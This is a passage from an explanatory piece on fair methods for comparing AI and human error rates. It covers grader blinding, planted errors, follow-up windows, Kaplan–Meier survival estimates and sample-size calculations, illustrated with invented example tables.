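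Next, the evaluator writes down what counts as an error, before seeing any results. The definition has to cover unfinished work. If people complete 350 of 400 tasks and make errors in 21 of them, their error rate is 6% when unfinished tasks are excluded, but almost 18% when they are counted as errors (71 of 400). AI systems sometimes leave work undone too. In TasteVal, two models refused one of the eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated this as missing data instead of a failure. Either rule can be sensible if it is applied to both people and AI.

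Graders then receive all the work in random order and in the same format, without names or any record of how long each piece took. They may still recognise AI's style, so the evaluator can check the blinding by asking them at the end to guess the source of each piece. If they are right much more than half the time, their opinions of AI may have affected their grades.

Graders should also spend the same effort on each piece. An evaluation can check this by planting similar errors in the AI's work and the people's. If graders find 80% of the errors planted in the AI's work and 60% of those planted in the people's, observed error rates of 4% for the AI and 6% for the people would suggest true rates of about 5% (4 ÷ 0.8) and 10% (6 ÷ 0.6).

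Some errors appear only when somebody uses the work, so the evaluator needs the same follow-up window for the AI and human work, as in the MASAI trial's two-year count of interval cancers. A month may be long enough for customer-service replies but too short for tax returns.

The final report should give more than one number, as these invented results show.

| | AI | People |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 400 | 400 |
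| Outputs with errors | 16 (4%) | 24 (6%) |
| Outputs with serious errors | 4 | 3 |
| Hours of work | 8 | 200 |
| Outputs with errors per hour | 2 | 0.12 |

The AI is more accurate per output, but it produces about 17 times as many faulty outputs per hour. The hourly rate shows how many errors the company's checkers will have to handle if the AI runs all day. Serious errors need their own row because the total can hide them. Here the AI made four and the people made three, which is too few to show a real difference. An employer can then assign a cost to each kind of error, as in the earlier comparison of coding agents and developers.

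### Errors not yet discovered

A company that wants an answer in June will have watched January's work for months but May's for only a few weeks. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, can use both. Here, an output "survives" until somebody finds an error in it.

In this invented example, an AI and a worker have each delivered 400 outputs. The company has tracked half of each set for six months and the other half for one month.

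| | AI | Worker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found in the first month, among all 400 outputs | 12 | 4 |
| Errors found in months two to six, among the older 200 | 1 | 8 |
| Simple count | 13 of 400 (3.3%) | 12 of 400 (3.0%) |
| Estimated share found to be wrong within six months | 3.5% | 5.0% |

The simple count makes the AI look slightly worse. It counts the 200 newer outputs as though they had already been through six months of use. This helps the worker more than the AI, because the worker's errors surface later.

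The survival estimate treats each period separately. In the first month, 396 of the worker's 400 outputs survived, or 99%. If two of the four errors were in the older half, 198 older outputs could still turn out to be wrong, and 190 of them survived to the end of the sixth month, or 96%. The chance of surviving both periods is 0.99 × 0.96, or about 95%, so an estimated 5% of the worker's outputs would turn out to be wrong within six months. The same calculation gives 3.5% for the AI.

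This method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, assumes that errors in the newer work will surface at the same pace as errors in the older work. That would be wrong if the company had switched to a better AI model in April or started checking more carefully. In that case, the company should analyse the work from before and after the change separately.

Survival analysis also can't reveal errors that nobody ever finds. If no new errors appear in the AI's work after the second month, there may be none left, or the rest may be too well hidden for ordinary use to expose. A thorough audit of a random sample can help distinguish these two cases. If the worker's errors are still appearing in the sixth month, the company needs a longer follow-up before it can compare totals.

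The failed attempts in METR's baseline pose a similar problem. If someone gives up after three hours, the task would have taken them longer than that, but how much longer is unknown. Likewise, if an output has no known errors after a month, any errors it contains take more than a month to surface. Survival analysis can use this partial information instead of discarding it, but it would still underestimate the task's length if the people who gave up would have needed longer than those who kept going.

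### How many outputs to compare

Even a fair test can give the wrong answer by chance. In the example with 400 outputs on each side, the AI's error rate was 4% and the people's was 6%, a difference of two percentage points. The uncertainty in that difference depends on both error rates and the number of outputs:

standard error = √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 400 + 0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 400) = 0.0154, or 1.54 percentage points

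A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about −1 to 5 points. The results are therefore compatible with the AI making many fewer errors than people or slightly more.

If the true rates really are 4% and 6%, a test of this size has only about a 25% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Researchers usually aim for a chance of at least 80%, which they call 80% power. The number of outputs needed on each side is:

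(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.06 × 0.94) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,860

The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting smaller differences takes far more data. To distinguish an error rate of 4% from one of 5%, the evaluator would need about 6,700 outputs on each side.

Giving AI and people the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed, because some tasks are difficult for everyone. Suppose the AI and the person both fail the same 2% of tasks, the AI alone fails another 2%, and the person alone fails another 4%. The error rates are still 4% and 6%, but an analysis that compares the two results on each task would need only about 1,170 tasks. The reduction is smaller when AI and people fail on different tasks.

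Large samples reduce the effect of chance but don't correct for errors found at different times. In the earlier example of an AI system and a worker with these same true error rates, the observed rates after a month were 2.8% for the AI and 1.2% for the worker. With 1,860 outputs from each, the 95% interval for the difference would be 0.7 to 2.5 percentage points. A company that stopped measuring then would have a statistically significant result that ranked the two in the wrong order.
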